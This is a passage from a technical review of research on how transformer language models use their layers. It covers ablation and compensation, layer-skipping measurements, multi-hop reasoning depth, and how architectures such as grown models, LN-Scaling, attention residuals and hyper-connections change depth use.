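| None | 1 | 1 |
| Midpoint (2) | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | 2 |
| Dataset mean (2.3) | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Replacing the activation with zero here pushes the true statement past its opposite and doubles the signal on the false one, rather than removing the neuron's signal. The dataset mean comes much closer to neutral, but not for every pair. If the two activations are 2.9 and 2.7, the same mean of 2.3 gives the first statement a dose of −5. In the models tested, mean replacement was near neutral on average with a balanced dataset, but reached doses as large as 5.1 when a pair's activations were close together. The dose from zero replacement depended on the pair's midpoint.

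Ahmad and colleagues then set the dose themselves and measured how much other neurons and weight directions contributed to the verdict. Within the natural range from −1 to 1, the contribution of a later component r roughly follows a line:

```
E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ
```

A component with a negative slope γ_r is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the core's signal. For one Qwen neuron, the fitted contribution goes from about −2.9 in the normal run to −1.8 at dose 0 and −0.6 at dose −1. Someone who compared only the first and last values would conclude that the neuron had compensated for the change. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. That proportion is weak evidence about models in general, because the selection included only components whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth.

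A line fitted at three doses predicted the response at doses in between fairly well, which is evidence against a backup that switches on abruptly. But the test used averages over hundreds of statements, and if the backup switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement, the average could still be a smooth curve. A quadratic curve also predicted these held-out points better than the line did. The experiment therefore supports a gradual average response more firmly than an exactly proportional one.

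In GPT-2 Small, the same method varied the output of two heads that copy a name to the answer position. Of the ten known heads that could respond, seven responded linearly, and all seven offset part of the change. Five of them were among Wang and colleagues' "backup" heads. This is the most direct challenge to the older account, though some of the fits depend heavily on including the normal run. Without that run, two of the heads that could respond no longer pass the test, and one head that the intervention can't affect passes it.

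### How much of the repair is a matter of dose

Suppose the later components in the "Kowalska" example respond linearly, restoring 0.6 logits for each logit lost. If the replacement takes the layer's contribution from 2 to −1 instead of to 0, the direct loss is 3, the repair is 1.8 and the total effect is 1.2. The larger dose produces 50 per cent more apparent repair, but the restored share is still 60 per cent. Differences in dose can therefore explain why studies find different amounts of repair, but not why repair occurs at all. At doses beyond the natural range, the response levels off, so the restored share would fall.

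The two accounts already agree about MLPs, since McGrath and colleagues, like Rushing and Nanda, had described neurons or layers that oppose a token in the intact model. The dose account replaces two end points with a measured curve and adds evidence that attention heads can work in the same way. Total effect is still an unreliable measure of importance, because a layer with a strong counterweight looks weaker under ablation than its direct effect suggests.

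Ahmad and colleagues seem to disagree more with Rushing and Nanda about normalisation, attributing at most 4.5 per cent of the response to it in an audit of three prominent neurons. But they replaced activations with values from the opposite statement, or more extreme ones, which needn't shrink the residual stream's norm as deletion does. They say their audit doesn't carry over to deletion, so Rushing and Nanda's finding still applies there.

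The dose account is convincing for selected neurons on a yes-or-no task. It explains much less about removing a whole layer, because a layer's update has thousands of entries and a replacement gives each feature in it a different dose. The account also doesn't rule out a true backup, which contributes nothing related to the core until the core is gone.

### What a large layer effect can mean

Compensation by a later layer also counts as an effect on the layer-skipping maps of Csordás and colleagues. In the "Kowalska" example, if we measure only contributions to that one logit, the later attention layer's contribution goes from 0.3 to 0.9, an effect of 2, which is twice the maximum on their plots. The MLP's contribution goes from −1.0 to −0.4, an effect of 0.6. A heatmap would show two strong links even though neither component built a new feature from the skipped layer's output.

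Compensation can also hide a link between layers. Suppose layer 10 writes a feature that layer 20 uses, and layer 15 writes the same feature when layer 10 is missing. Skipping layer 10 then changes layer 15 but not layer 20, so the cell for layers 10 and 15 is bright and the cell for layers 10 and 20 is dark, even though layer 20 relies on layer 10 in the intact model.

The weak effects in Llama's second half are harder to attribute to repair, since a late layer that compensated strongly would itself have a bright cell. McGrath and colleagues did find compensation from about the middle of Chinchilla onwards, but they used a different model and a different measurement. A layer may need only a small change in its whole update to restore the leading token's logit.

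A large effect of one layer on another can therefore mean that the later layer reads the earlier one's output, repairs the damage from skipping it, or receives an abnormal input. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing normalisation at its scale from the normal run, which removes one kind of abnormality. In the four-feature example with normalisation, this reduces the false effect of layer 1 on layer 3 from 0.5 to 0. Skipping a layer also removes anything it writes on every text, which later layers normally receive, and only a more natural replacement for the layer's output avoids this.

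Combining these ideas would give a control that separates all three. A researcher could take an earlier layer s and a later layer l, run a matched prompt that differs in one feature, and move s's update in steps towards its value on that prompt. Only the input to l would change, as in the local variant of layer skipping, with normalisation frozen. If l responds to skipping but not to this replacement, the likely cause is an abnormal input or a feature that both prompts share. If l writes back the direction that s has lost, it is compensating, and the steps show whether it does so in proportion to the loss or only past some threshold. If l writes a different direction that moves towards the one it writes on the matched prompt, it is using the feature to compute something else. Letting the layers between s and l respond as well would then show how much they add or repair.

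## Whether harder problems use more layers

Another way to look for composition is to check whether a model uses more of its layers on harder problems. If the model computes intermediate results one after another in a single forward pass, each result must be in the residual stream before the layer that uses it runs. Csordás and colleagues therefore expected models to use more layers on questions with more steps.

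A model could add the extra layers before or after the ones it uses for an easier problem. Suppose each hop takes three layers, and a model answers a two-hop question in layers 10 to 15. It could answer a four-hop question in layers 10 to 21 or in layers 4 to 15. Measuring when the answer appears would detect the change only in the first case. A model that joins hops in parallel, using the shortcut whose depth grows with log k, would need one more round of joining for four hops than for two.

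### Depth scores by difficulty and number of hops

Csordás and colleagues computed the depth score for MATH problems at each difficulty level and for MQuAKE questions with each number of hops, using 20 random examples per level. The depth score is the average layer index, weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. It didn't rise with difficulty or number of hops, and the same was true in Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen 3 models. They conclude that the models run everything through a fixed circuit rather than splitting a problem into parts and recombining the solutions, but they leave open how a fixed circuit could solve such varied problems.

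The depth score might hardly change even if harder problems use more layers. Suppose that skipping any of the first 16 layers of a 32-layer model has an effect of 0.5, and skipping any later layer has an effect of 0.1. The model's depth score is then 11.2. If harder questions need two more layers, so that the effects of layers 17 and 18 rise to 0.5, the score becomes 11.7. A change of half a layer is easy to miss with 20 questions that differ in wording, length and subject.

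The score also counts only effects that reach later tokens through attention. If a model resolves all four hops at the last token of the question, those steps change the score only to the extent that attention carries their intermediate results to later tokens.

### Everyday language, school mathematics and contest mathematics

Hu and colleagues compared HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24 in twelve Qwen 2.5 models. These come in four sizes, each with a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a version that DeepSeek trained on long chains of thought from its R1 model. Hu and colleagues report that effective depth stays largely the same across the three tasks, under all three of their definitions. The table counts how many of the twelve models have a later, equal or earlier effective depth on AIME24 than on HellaSwag:

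| Definition | Later on AIME24 | Same | Earlier on AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine turns positive | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| KL below half its maximum | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Top-5 overlap above 0.3 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

No shift is larger than four layers, and the direction depends on the definition. Under the cosine definition the layer tends to shift later, from 26 or 27 to 30 in all three 14B models. This probably reflects the kind of text more than the difficulty. Averaged over the twelve models, the cosine turns positive about 62 per cent of the way through the layers on HellaSwag and about 66 per cent on both GSM8K and AIME24, although AIME24's contest problems are far harder than GSM8K's grade-school ones.

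Training on long chains of thought doesn't consistently increase effective depth either. On AIME24, the layers for the base version and the long-reasoning version are:

| Size | Cosine | KL | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 16 → 17 | 23 → 24 | 23 → 24 |
| 7B | 16 → 16 | 23 → 24 | 24 → 24 |
| 14B | 30 → 30 | 42 → 41 | 45 → 44 |
| 32B | 46 → 46 | 59 → 57 | 60 → 58 |

Hu and colleagues infer that long-reasoning models do better because they reason over longer text rather than because they compute more deeply at each token. This is plausible, since each token the model writes starts a new pass through all the layers. But they didn't vary the length of the text, so their comparison is evidence against deeper computation but doesn't test whether longer text explains the improvement.

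### Family stories with a one-word answer

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* reaches a partly different conclusion using a more controlled task based on family stories. Each story chains together 2 to 10 relations and contains no irrelevant facts. The answer is always a single token, so the model can't write out any steps first. The study tested pretrained GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters on 100 stories of each length.

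The logit lens gives family words a high total probability from about two thirds of the way through each network. In most of the smaller models, accuracy starts to rise at the same layer for short and long stories, and it remains low. In Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it starts to rise several layers earlier for short stories. Step-by-step composition would produce this pattern, but uncertainty could have a similar effect. If a long story leaves the model less sure of the answer, the right word may become the most probable at a later layer even though the model takes no extra steps.

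Causal patching gives a different result for the pretrained models. In longer stories, information about a changed relation spreads from its own token to other positions at earlier layers. On average, it also reaches the final token earlier, which could leave more layers to work out the answer. But when the stories had more varied relations, the information no longer reached the final token earlier in longer stories.

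The main patching experiment also used stories that contained only brothers and sisters until one relation was changed to a parent, uncle or aunt. A model could answer these by finding the one non-sibling relation, however long the chain is, so the number of hops may overstate the number of steps the model needs.

### After training on the task

The study then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, computing the loss only on the answer token. The constrained version used LoRA to change only the attention weights, while the free version could change every weight. Both versions learned to solve new stories of the same lengths as those in training.

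With constrained training, the logit lens shows the answer at about the same depth for every chain length. But patching shows that the models start mixing information across tokens earlier and finish later for longer chains. This mixing still happens within roughly the same range of layers as before training.

With free training, both methods show that models use more layers for longer chains. For long stories, the right answer becomes readable in later layers, especially in the larger models, and information moves between tokens through much more of the network. Information about early relations also travels through later family words in the story, which suggests that these models start combining relations before they reach the question.

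The freely trained models lost their general language ability. Their perplexity on Wikipedia text rose above 1,000, while GPT-2 XL's rose only from 14.2 to 14.5 with constrained training. Constrained training did badly damage the smallest Pythia models, however. The study suggests that a general-purpose model needs some layers for other work, such as joining word fragments in the early layers, which leaves fewer for long chains.

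Only the models with constrained training kept their accuracy on stories with 11 to 15 hops. The study suggests that the freely trained models had no spare layers for longer stories. But the constrained models solved long chains at about the same depth as short ones, so they probably don't use a separate layer for each hop. Separate layers may be unnecessary because the family trees have only three generations, so long stories contain more siblings and may allow shortcuts.

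Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found a closer link between hops and layers by training GPT-2-style models from scratch. Their larger dataset links 500 invented people by 20 kinds of relation, and the models answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" in one pass. The number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops. In a model trained on four-hop questions, the people along the chain became readable in successively deeper layers.

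Learning this ability took a lot of training data. Three-hop questions needed ten times as many training examples as two-hop questions, and four-hop questions needed a hundred times as many. When Yao and colleagues fixed the first two relations in every four-hop question, the two-hop amount was enough. The extra data is therefore needed mainly because there are so many possible combinations of relations, 160,000 for four hops with 20 relations. Ordinary text is unlikely to cover many of these combinations, so a pretrained model may never learn to use its depth in this way.

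*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, from layer 5 onwards, the layers of its model act almost like a linear map on one-hop queries, but less so on two-hop queries. This suggests that the upper layers do more nonlinear computation when the model has to combine two facts.

### Update size and cosine on the same stories

An appendix to *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* repeats the measurements of update size and residual cosine similarity on the family stories. Most pretrained models show the usual pattern, in which later updates are smaller and more closely aligned with the residual stream. The main exception is Phi-1, whose cosine trend appears to be reversed.

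The effect of chain length in pretrained models is small and inconsistent. In some middle and late layers, updates are slightly larger for longer chains when averaged over all tokens, but not at the final token. Most of the computation for the answer should happen at the final token, because the question isn't complete until then. Longer stories also contain a different mix of tokens, which could shift the average even if no token needed more computation.

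Where the cosine differs with chain length, it tends to be closer to zero for *shorter* chains. Under the usual interpretation, this would mean that easier stories involve more new features. GPT-2 and Pythia sometimes show the opposite pattern.

The result is clearer in the trained models, where the cosine is markedly lower for longer chains in almost all sizes and under both kinds of training. The study interprets this as a sign of more novel computation on harder stories. A lower cosine can't establish that, since a layer that rearranges old features can also have a cosine near zero. But the result shows that the cosine can vary with chain length, so the weak variation in pretrained models is some evidence that they process short and long chains in much the same way.

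The constrained models show this difference in cosine similarity even though the logit lens finds their answers at the same depth for every chain length. So layers may do different work on harder problems even when the logit lens shows no change in depth.

### How averaging and written steps can hide depth

Most tokens in a written answer need little computation. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) recorded, for each token, the first layer at which the logit lens comes close to the final distribution. In one answer from GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with 36 layers, words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while results after an equals sign and the final answer settled late. If 5 tokens out of 100 settle ten layers later on a harder problem, the average moves by only half a layer, so measures averaged over all answer tokens, like those of Hu and colleagues,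 would barely show the change.

The depth score of Csordás and colleagues can also miss differences because it uses the largest effect on any later token. A single token that relies on late layers can give an easy question the same score as a hard one.

Chen and colleagues also measured the share of tokens that settle in roughly the last 15 per cent of layers. After sorting answers into five groups by this share, they found that it had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy across 32 combinations of model and test. This isn't evidence that harder problems use more depth. Models get harder questions wrong more often, so if those questions produced more late-settling tokens, that would lower the correlation. Answer length may explain part of the result, because longer answers were usually less accurate and, if their extra text is mostly easy words, also have a smaller share of late-settling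 tokens.

Benchmark difficulty is a poor measure of chain length, because a contest problem can be hard without any of its written steps being deep. Once a model has written down an intermediate result, it can read it back instead of computing it again. In the GPT-OSS example, the number 13 settles at earlier and earlier layers after it first appears. A model that composes within each pass could therefore use the same depth per token on GSM8K and AIME24 and write more steps for the harder problem.

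This explanation works less well for MQuAKE, where the answer is usually a name. The model's ability to solve the questions matters more there.

### Whether the model solves the problem at all

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE. The model correctly answered 275 four-hop questions for which it knew all the component facts. It got 565 wrong, including 397 for which it knew all the component facts but couldn't combine them. These counts leave out questions that it answered correctly without knowing every fact. If similar proportions held for the models that Csordás and colleagues tested, a sample of 20 four-hop questions would include only six or seven that the model could solve from known facts, and an average over the whole sample would mostly describe failed attempts.

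Language models can fail at even very simple chains of reasoning. In a test from *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a model has to follow a link from one person to another and then retrieve a birth year. There are three people to choose from, so guessing gives 33.3 per cent accuracy. With no background text in the prompt, every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within 5 percentage points of that guessing rate. Those transformers showed this first sign of two-hop reasoning only after a trillion tokens of training.

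Some models may fail two-hop questions because they complete the first hop too late. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that lower layers resolve the first hop and upper layers the second. When a model failed, inserting a later layer's vector into an earlier layer, so that it passed through the layers in between again, often produced the right answer. In such cases the model needed more layers than it had left, so the deeper computation it needed can't appear in an ordinary run.

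*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) lets models skip or repeat layers and searches for sequences of layers that give the right answer. On mathematics problems at five difficulty levels, harder problems needed more executed layers. But allowing repeats also gives the search more sequences to try, so some of the gain may come from finding one that gives the right answer by chance. These experiments are better evidence that extra depth could help than that models already use more layers on harder problems.

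A model can also answer a multi-hop question correctly without taking the steps in order. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, Liu and colleagues could read the final answer at the last token from about layer 4 on average. They could read the first intermediate answer, at the token for the person or thing the question starts from, only from about layer 6. On two-hop questions, the answers appeared in the expected order, with the intermediate answer readable from about layer 5 and the final answer from about layer 10.

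The researchers read a vector by inserting it into another prompt and recording what the model wrote. The model processes the vector further in that prompt, so the final answer may not have been complete at layer 4. They also found that early recall of the answer influences the model's choice, more strongly in weaker models and on questions with more hops. If longer questions contain more words associated with the answer, a model may guess more and compose less as the number of hops increases, so it wouldn't necessarily use more layers.

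The family-story study also has this problem, because its patching experiments include stories that the model gets wrong. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the logit lens is up to 50 per cent accurate on ten-hop stories at intermediate layers, but accuracy falls to 10 per cent at the last layer, where the model often predicts a blank to be filled in. This may be partly because the prompts don't use the model's chat format. Counting only final answers would classify many of these stories as unsolved even though the right relation was the top prediction at an earlier layer.

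### Two-step recall inside one forward pass

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives more direct evidence that a model can compose facts in a single pass. The paper studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". To reach this answer by composing facts, it has to identify Texas as the state containing Dallas and then Austin as the capital of Texas.

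Lindsey and colleagues trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLPs, made up of 30 million features that are each active only on certain inputs. They then used it to trace which features influence which others on this prompt. The resulting graph has a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also has a shortcut alongside this path.

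Because the substitute only approximates the model, they tested the path in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the ones that promote naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the capital-naming features but hardly affected the "Texas" ones. They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". This is strong evidence of composition, because replacing only the intermediate result, Texas, with California changed the answer to California's capital.

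Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. They present these examples to show that such mechanisms exist in certain contexts, not to estimate how common they are.

The Dallas circuit is therefore compatible with a flat depth score. If one-step and two-step recall both fit into layers that the model uses for every question, the second step needn't change the average. A shortcut that answers some questions without the intermediate fact would weaken any trend further. The circuit does contradict the general claim that models never solve part of a problem and build on the result within a forward pass. The depth scores show only that longer or harder questions produced no shift towards later layers in the models Csordás and colleagues tested.

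It is less clear whether the circuit also meets their stricter standard, which requires a mechanism that can either give the answer itself or feed another high-level mechanism. The first step, from Dallas to Texas, would qualify if the same features also produce the answer when someone asks which state Dallas is in. Swapping Texas for California shows that the second step uses the state, but it doesn't test whether the model reuses the first step to answer that simpler question.

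## Comparing models built or trained differently

In a regression on 132 openly available base models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models tended to score higher on benchmarks, even after controlling for the width of the residual stream and of the MLPs. The regression didn't include the amount of training data, which usually grows with model size, so it can't establish that the extra layers cause the higher scores.

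Comparing models that differ in a known way gives better evidence about what extra layers do. It also tests the measurements, because a good measure of depth use should change if a different architecture or training method makes late layers build more on earlier ones.

### Mapping a small model onto a larger one

Extra layers might let a model compute features that a shallower model can't, or they might spread the same computation over more and smaller steps. To find out which, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps that predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The small model has 28 layers and the large one 48. They trained a separate map for every pair of layers, 1,344 in all, which took 80 GPU-days. The error of each map is

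```
error(l, m) = ||h_l(14B) − f_lm(h_m(1.5B))|| / ||h_l(14B)||
```

where f_lm is the map from layer m of the small model to layer l of the large one. An error of 0 is a perfect prediction, and predicting a vector of zeros gives an error of 1.

They reasoned that if the large model did new kinds of computation, only about 28 of its layers would be easy to predict from the small model's states. Instead, the prediction errors form a diagonal pattern, in which each layer of the large model is easiest to predict from a layer at about the same relative depth. For example, layer 24 of 48 is easiest to predict from layer 14 of 28. They conclude that the large model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the small one.

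If the large model finished the small model's whole computation in its first 28 layers and then built on the result in the other 20, its layer 28 would match the small model's last layer. The diagonal is evidence against this. But both models start from token embeddings and end with a vector for the output matrix, so their first and last layers should match in any case. A large model that did everything the small one does at the same relative pace, and composed extra features along the way, would also produce a diagonal.

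Low errors would be the evidence against extra features, but an error can be low even when the map misses something important. Suppose a map predicts a state perfectly except for one new feature, which is at right angles to the rest of the state and a tenth as long. The error is only 0.10, even if later layers amplify this feature and it determines the answer. The error can also be 0.10 when the state contains a constant part ten times as long as the part that varies with the text. A map that always outputs the constant has this error, although it predicts none of the variation.

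A linear map can also partly predict a feature it can't compute exactly. Suppose the small model represents "this is in French" and "this is a question" as independent features, each present half the time. The large model composes a third feature that is present only when both are. The best linear prediction of the third feature from the other two explains two thirds of its variance, so most of a newly composed feature would look as if the small model already had it.

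High errors would be ambiguous too. The small model's stream has 1,536 dimensions and the large one's has 5,120, so the large model can store many more facts without composing anything new. Inserting the predicted vector into the large model and running its remaining layers would be more informative. If the large model then performed no better than the small one, its advantage would come from the part of the vector that the map misses.

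Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one pair of models, chosen so that both would fit on one GPU. They say the result needs checking on other models, including deeper ones.

### Sharing layers, and leaving out the question

In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights, so a model that learns to multiply in layer 10 can't multiply in layer 20 unless it learns multiplication again there. A Universal Transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so every operation it learns is available at several depths. MoEUT is a Universal Transformer with a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the model's weights.

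Csordás and colleagues trained MoEUT and a standard transformer from scratch on arithmetic problems, using the 244-million-parameter size. They trained two versions of each design, one to predict the whole text and one to predict only the answers. The numbers in an arithmetic question are unpredictable, so a model that has to predict them can only learn how to spread its probability over the possible digits, but the answer follows from the question.

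The standard transformer trained on the whole text had erasure maps like those of large language models, with little use of the second half of its layers. It used considerably more of its layers when trained on answers alone. MoEUT used more layers than the standard transformer in both cases, and the effect was stronger with answers alone. The results of residual erasure therefore depend on both the architecture and the training objective.

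All the models did well on problems like those in training, but they differed on chains of multiplication and division longer than any they had seen:

| | Trained on the whole text | Trained on answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Within each design, the version that used more layers was also more accurate. Between designs, this was true only when the models were trained on answers alone. When trained on the whole text, MoEUT used more layers than the standard transformer but solved fewer problems.

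The erasure maps cover only four examples, which the researchers compared by eye, and all the models got one of these wrong. Tokens can also stay important for more layers because of late copying rather than because the model takes more steps. So the comparison is a reason to study shared layers further, but not much evidence that they cause deeper composition.

It does suggest that the way a model uses its depth forms early in training. When Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic, leaving the question out of the training objective made no visible difference.

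### Models that grow during training

A less strict way to encourage repeated computation is to copy layers during training and let the copies diverge. Saunshi and colleagues proposed one such method, MIDAS, in 2024 and found that it improved reasoning. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models trained this way also use their depth differently.

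Their larger, 1.7-billion-parameter model starts with 4 layers and ends with 24. At each of five growth steps, MIDAS copies a block of four layers from the middle of the network and inserts the copy right after the original. LIDAS, their own variant, instead copies the four layers around the exact middle, even if these belong to two different blocks. Because the model is shallow for much of its training, training it takes about 77 per cent of the computation needed to train a baseline with 24 layers from the start.

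The grown 1.7B models have higher depth scores than the baseline on both MATH and MQuAKE. Kapl and colleagues weight each layer by its effect on predictions at later tokens rather than on later layers' updates, so a higher score means that late layers matter more for those predictions, not necessarily that they feed more into other layers. With the tuned lens, on a task where the model has to look up a variable's value, the baseline reaches its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models keep improving up to the last layer.

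In a smaller model with 360 million parameters and 32 layers, the results are less consistent. Both grown versions have higher depth scores than the baseline on MATH, but only MIDAS does on MQuAKE.

Grown models also allow a check on the measurements, because the researchers know which layers started as copies. In the middle of the network, the relative size of attention's update rises from the first to the last layer of each block and drops at the start of the next. In MIDAS, attention's cosine with the stream follows the same cycle, rising from around zero or slightly negative to slightly positive. When Kapl and colleagues grew the 1.7B model three layers at a time and the 360M model eight layers at a time, the cosine again peaked at the end of each block. Both measurements therefore detect structure that the training method created.

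Layer skipping also shows how the layers in a block depend on each other. Skipping a block's second layer is especially disruptive, often most of all to the third layer. When Kapl and colleagues removed earlier updates from the input of one layer at a time, they found that the third layer of each middle block depends directly on almost all layers before it. This is consistent with the third layer combining earlier results, although the test doesn't show which features it combines.

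Swapping two blocks of four layers also does relatively little damage to the grown models, while the baseline deteriorates quickly. But reversing four consecutive layers harms the grown models much more, particularly when those layers straddle a boundary between blocks. The order of layers within these sequences therefore matters, even though the blocks are largely interchangeable. Interchangeable blocks are not always redundant, because a block that performs a useful operation on whatever is in the stream can work at several depths.

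### LN-Scaling and the missing late layers

Sun and colleagues designed LN-Scaling to make deep layers more useful. It multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l, which is 1 in the first layer and about 0.18 in the 32nd. They argue, from theory and experiments, that this slows the growth in variance that causes the curse of depth, so deep layers contribute more, while keeping the stable training of pre-normalisation models.

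Kapl and colleagues found that LN-Scaling had the opposite of its intended effect in both model sizes. Compared with the baseline, the depth score was lower, the lens's top five tokens agreed with the final ones at an earlier layer, and accuracy on the variable task peaked earlier. Skipping late layers also changed later computation less.

One reason may be that LN-Scaling shrinks late updates as well as the stream they are added to. In the toy model of equal updates at right angles, the 32nd update is 0.18 times as long as the stream. If a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, the l-th update instead has length 1/√l. The squared length of the stream before the 32nd layer is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/31, or about 4.03, and the 32nd update is only 0.09 times as long as the stream. The stream grows much less, but the last update turns it only half as far as it does without scaling.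 Training can offset this by giving late layers larger weights, so the calculation describes the model at the start of training rather than the finished model.

Kapl and colleagues suggest that the benefits of LN-Scaling may fade in larger models, since Sun and colleagues tested it at smaller scales. That doesn't explain why LN-Scaling also lowered depth use at 360M. Another possible cause is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that LN-Scaling works best with a learning rate five times that of the standard design, and that changing the rate alters measurements of its layers. Kapl and colleagues list one learning rate per model size and mention no separate tuning for LN-Scaling.

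The scores of the 1.7B models make it harder still to treat depth use as a measure of quality. "Primitives" is an average over five synthetic tasks, such as continuing a repeated list or looking up a variable:

| Model | Loss on new text | Math word problems | Primitives | Variable task used with the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% | 48.8% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% | 62.0% |
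| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% | 68.8% |
| LN-Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% | 71.9% |

Kapl and colleagues emphasise that the grown models combine higher depth scores with better reasoning. But LN-Scaling has the lowest depth score and still outperforms the baseline and MIDAS on the primitives. On the variable task, it peaks at the earliest layer and has the highest accuracy. A model that finishes a task in its early layers may have learned an efficient way to do it.

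These differences are also quite noisy. Repeating the 360M runs with a different random seed raised MIDAS's score on the primitives from 28.2 to 34.1 per cent, from below the baseline to above it. LIDAS went from slightly better than the baseline on math word problems to slightly worse, although it was clearly better in both runs after extra training on mathematical text. The gains at 1.7B are larger, but each comes from a single training run.

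### Changing the residual stream itself

Growing a model or scaling its layers leaves the residual stream as a plain sum. Wang and colleagues compared ten designs, several of which replace that sum. They kept the total size at about 400 million parameters, because deeper models would otherwise have more parameters and could be better for that reason alone. To keep the size fixed, they traded width for depth, from 16 layers with a stream of 1,216 dimensions to 32 layers with 896. Some designs went up to 70 layers with 640 dimensions. They tuned the learning rate for each design.

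Only two of the ten designs consistently improved as they became deeper and narrower:

- **Full attention residuals** give each attention or MLP step a weighted average of the token embedding and all earlier steps' outputs. The weights depend on the token and sum to one, so a late layer can put most of its weight on a single early result.
- **Hyper-connections** keep four streams side by side. Each step reads a learned mixture of the four and writes its result back to each with a learned strength. The streams also mix with one another between steps.

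To measure depth use, Wang and colleagues skipped and swapped layers in the 32-layer models. They left out pairs whose earlier layer lies in the first quarter of the network, because the first few layers matter in almost every design. They then counted how many of the remaining pairs had a causal score (the effect of skipping one layer on a later layer's update) above 0.45, and how many had a permutation score above 0.15:

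| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Causal score above 0.45 | Permutation score above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |

If layers are numbered from 0, there are 276 such pairs, so the causal shares correspond to about 3, 44 and 19 pairs. Even with full attention residuals, most late layers have no strong effect on one another by this standard. The thresholds are also arbitrary, and different ones could change the ratios a lot.

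Still, the two designs that gain from depth are the ones whose late layers interact more. This is some of the best evidence that layer skipping measures something relevant to depth. It also shows that training a deep transformer on text doesn't inevitably produce weak late layers, since all these models had the same data and nearly the same number of parameters. Siji and colleagues found weak late layers in protein models too, so the pattern isn't limited to text. Both findings fit the idea that the ordinary residual sum contributes to the pattern, though the protein study didn't test other residual designs.

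However, the scores rank the two successful designs in the wrong order. Hyper-connections have the lower loss at both depths but also the lower scores. When Wang and colleagues removed single layers and tested the models on easy science questions, the first layer was crucial and most later ones mattered little in both hyper-connections and the standard design. Full attention residuals were sensitive to the removal of a wider range of layers. Accuracy after removing one layer therefore didn't show a difference between hyper-connections and the standard design that the other two measurements showed.

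Causal scores may also mean different things in different designs. In a standard model, h_{l+1} − h_l is exactly what layer l writes. With full attention residuals, each layer receives a newly weighted average, which Wang and colleagues treat as the model's state when they compare representations. If they did the same for the causal score, the difference between two states also reflects changes in the averaging weights, so it isn't a layer's update. The permutation score avoids this problem because it depends only on the model's loss, and it shows the same contrast with the standard design.

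Models with full attention residuals should have higher causal scores in any case. If a layer puts half its weight on one earlier output, removing that output changes the layer's input far more than removing one of 30 similar terms from a sum would. The layer does depend on that output, but it might only be copying it.

Two variants that use fewer resources lose much of the benefit. Block attention residuals store only eight sums of consecutive outputs instead of every output. This variant performs best with 20 layers and is worse with 32. Wang and colleagues found that the first eight layers of the 32-layer version put almost no weight on what the model has computed so far and instead read the token embedding again. Layers that all read the embedding work in parallel, so they can't build on one another.

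The other variant constrains hyper-connections so that each mixing step is a kind of averaging, which makes training more stable but gradually makes the streams alike. For example, if two streams exchange a quarter of their content at every step, the difference between them halves each time and falls to about a thousandth after ten steps. Wang and colleagues measured how many distinct directions the combined mixing steps preserve. On a scale from 1 to 4 for four streams, the constrained version scored 1.4 to 1.7 and the original 2.5 to 2.8. The constrained version does best at 24 layers and is less sensitive to swapping layers than the original.

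The more efficient variants matter because large models need both stability and efficiency. Kimi K3 uses block attention residuals, and DeepSeek V4 uses a form of hyper-connections. The advantage of the original hyper-connections is also uncertain at larger scale. In models with 1.6 billion parameters, full attention residuals still improved with depth, but hyper-connections showed no clear trend. Wang and colleagues attribute this to hyper-connections' sensitivity to training settings, and one of their 500M runs with hyper-connections became unstable.

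Adding layers also increases compute and memory use, even when the parameter count stays fixed. Going from 16 to 70 layers raised the computation for reading a 4,096-token text by almost half and more than doubled the memory for stored keys and values.

### Sparsity, and whether better models score higher

If growing variance makes late layers ineffective, other ways of reducing it should also help. Muhtar and colleagues tested several, which they broadly call sparsity. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero during training, and longer training texts leave more attention weights close to zero. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values. A mixture of experts uses only some of its MLP weights for each token.

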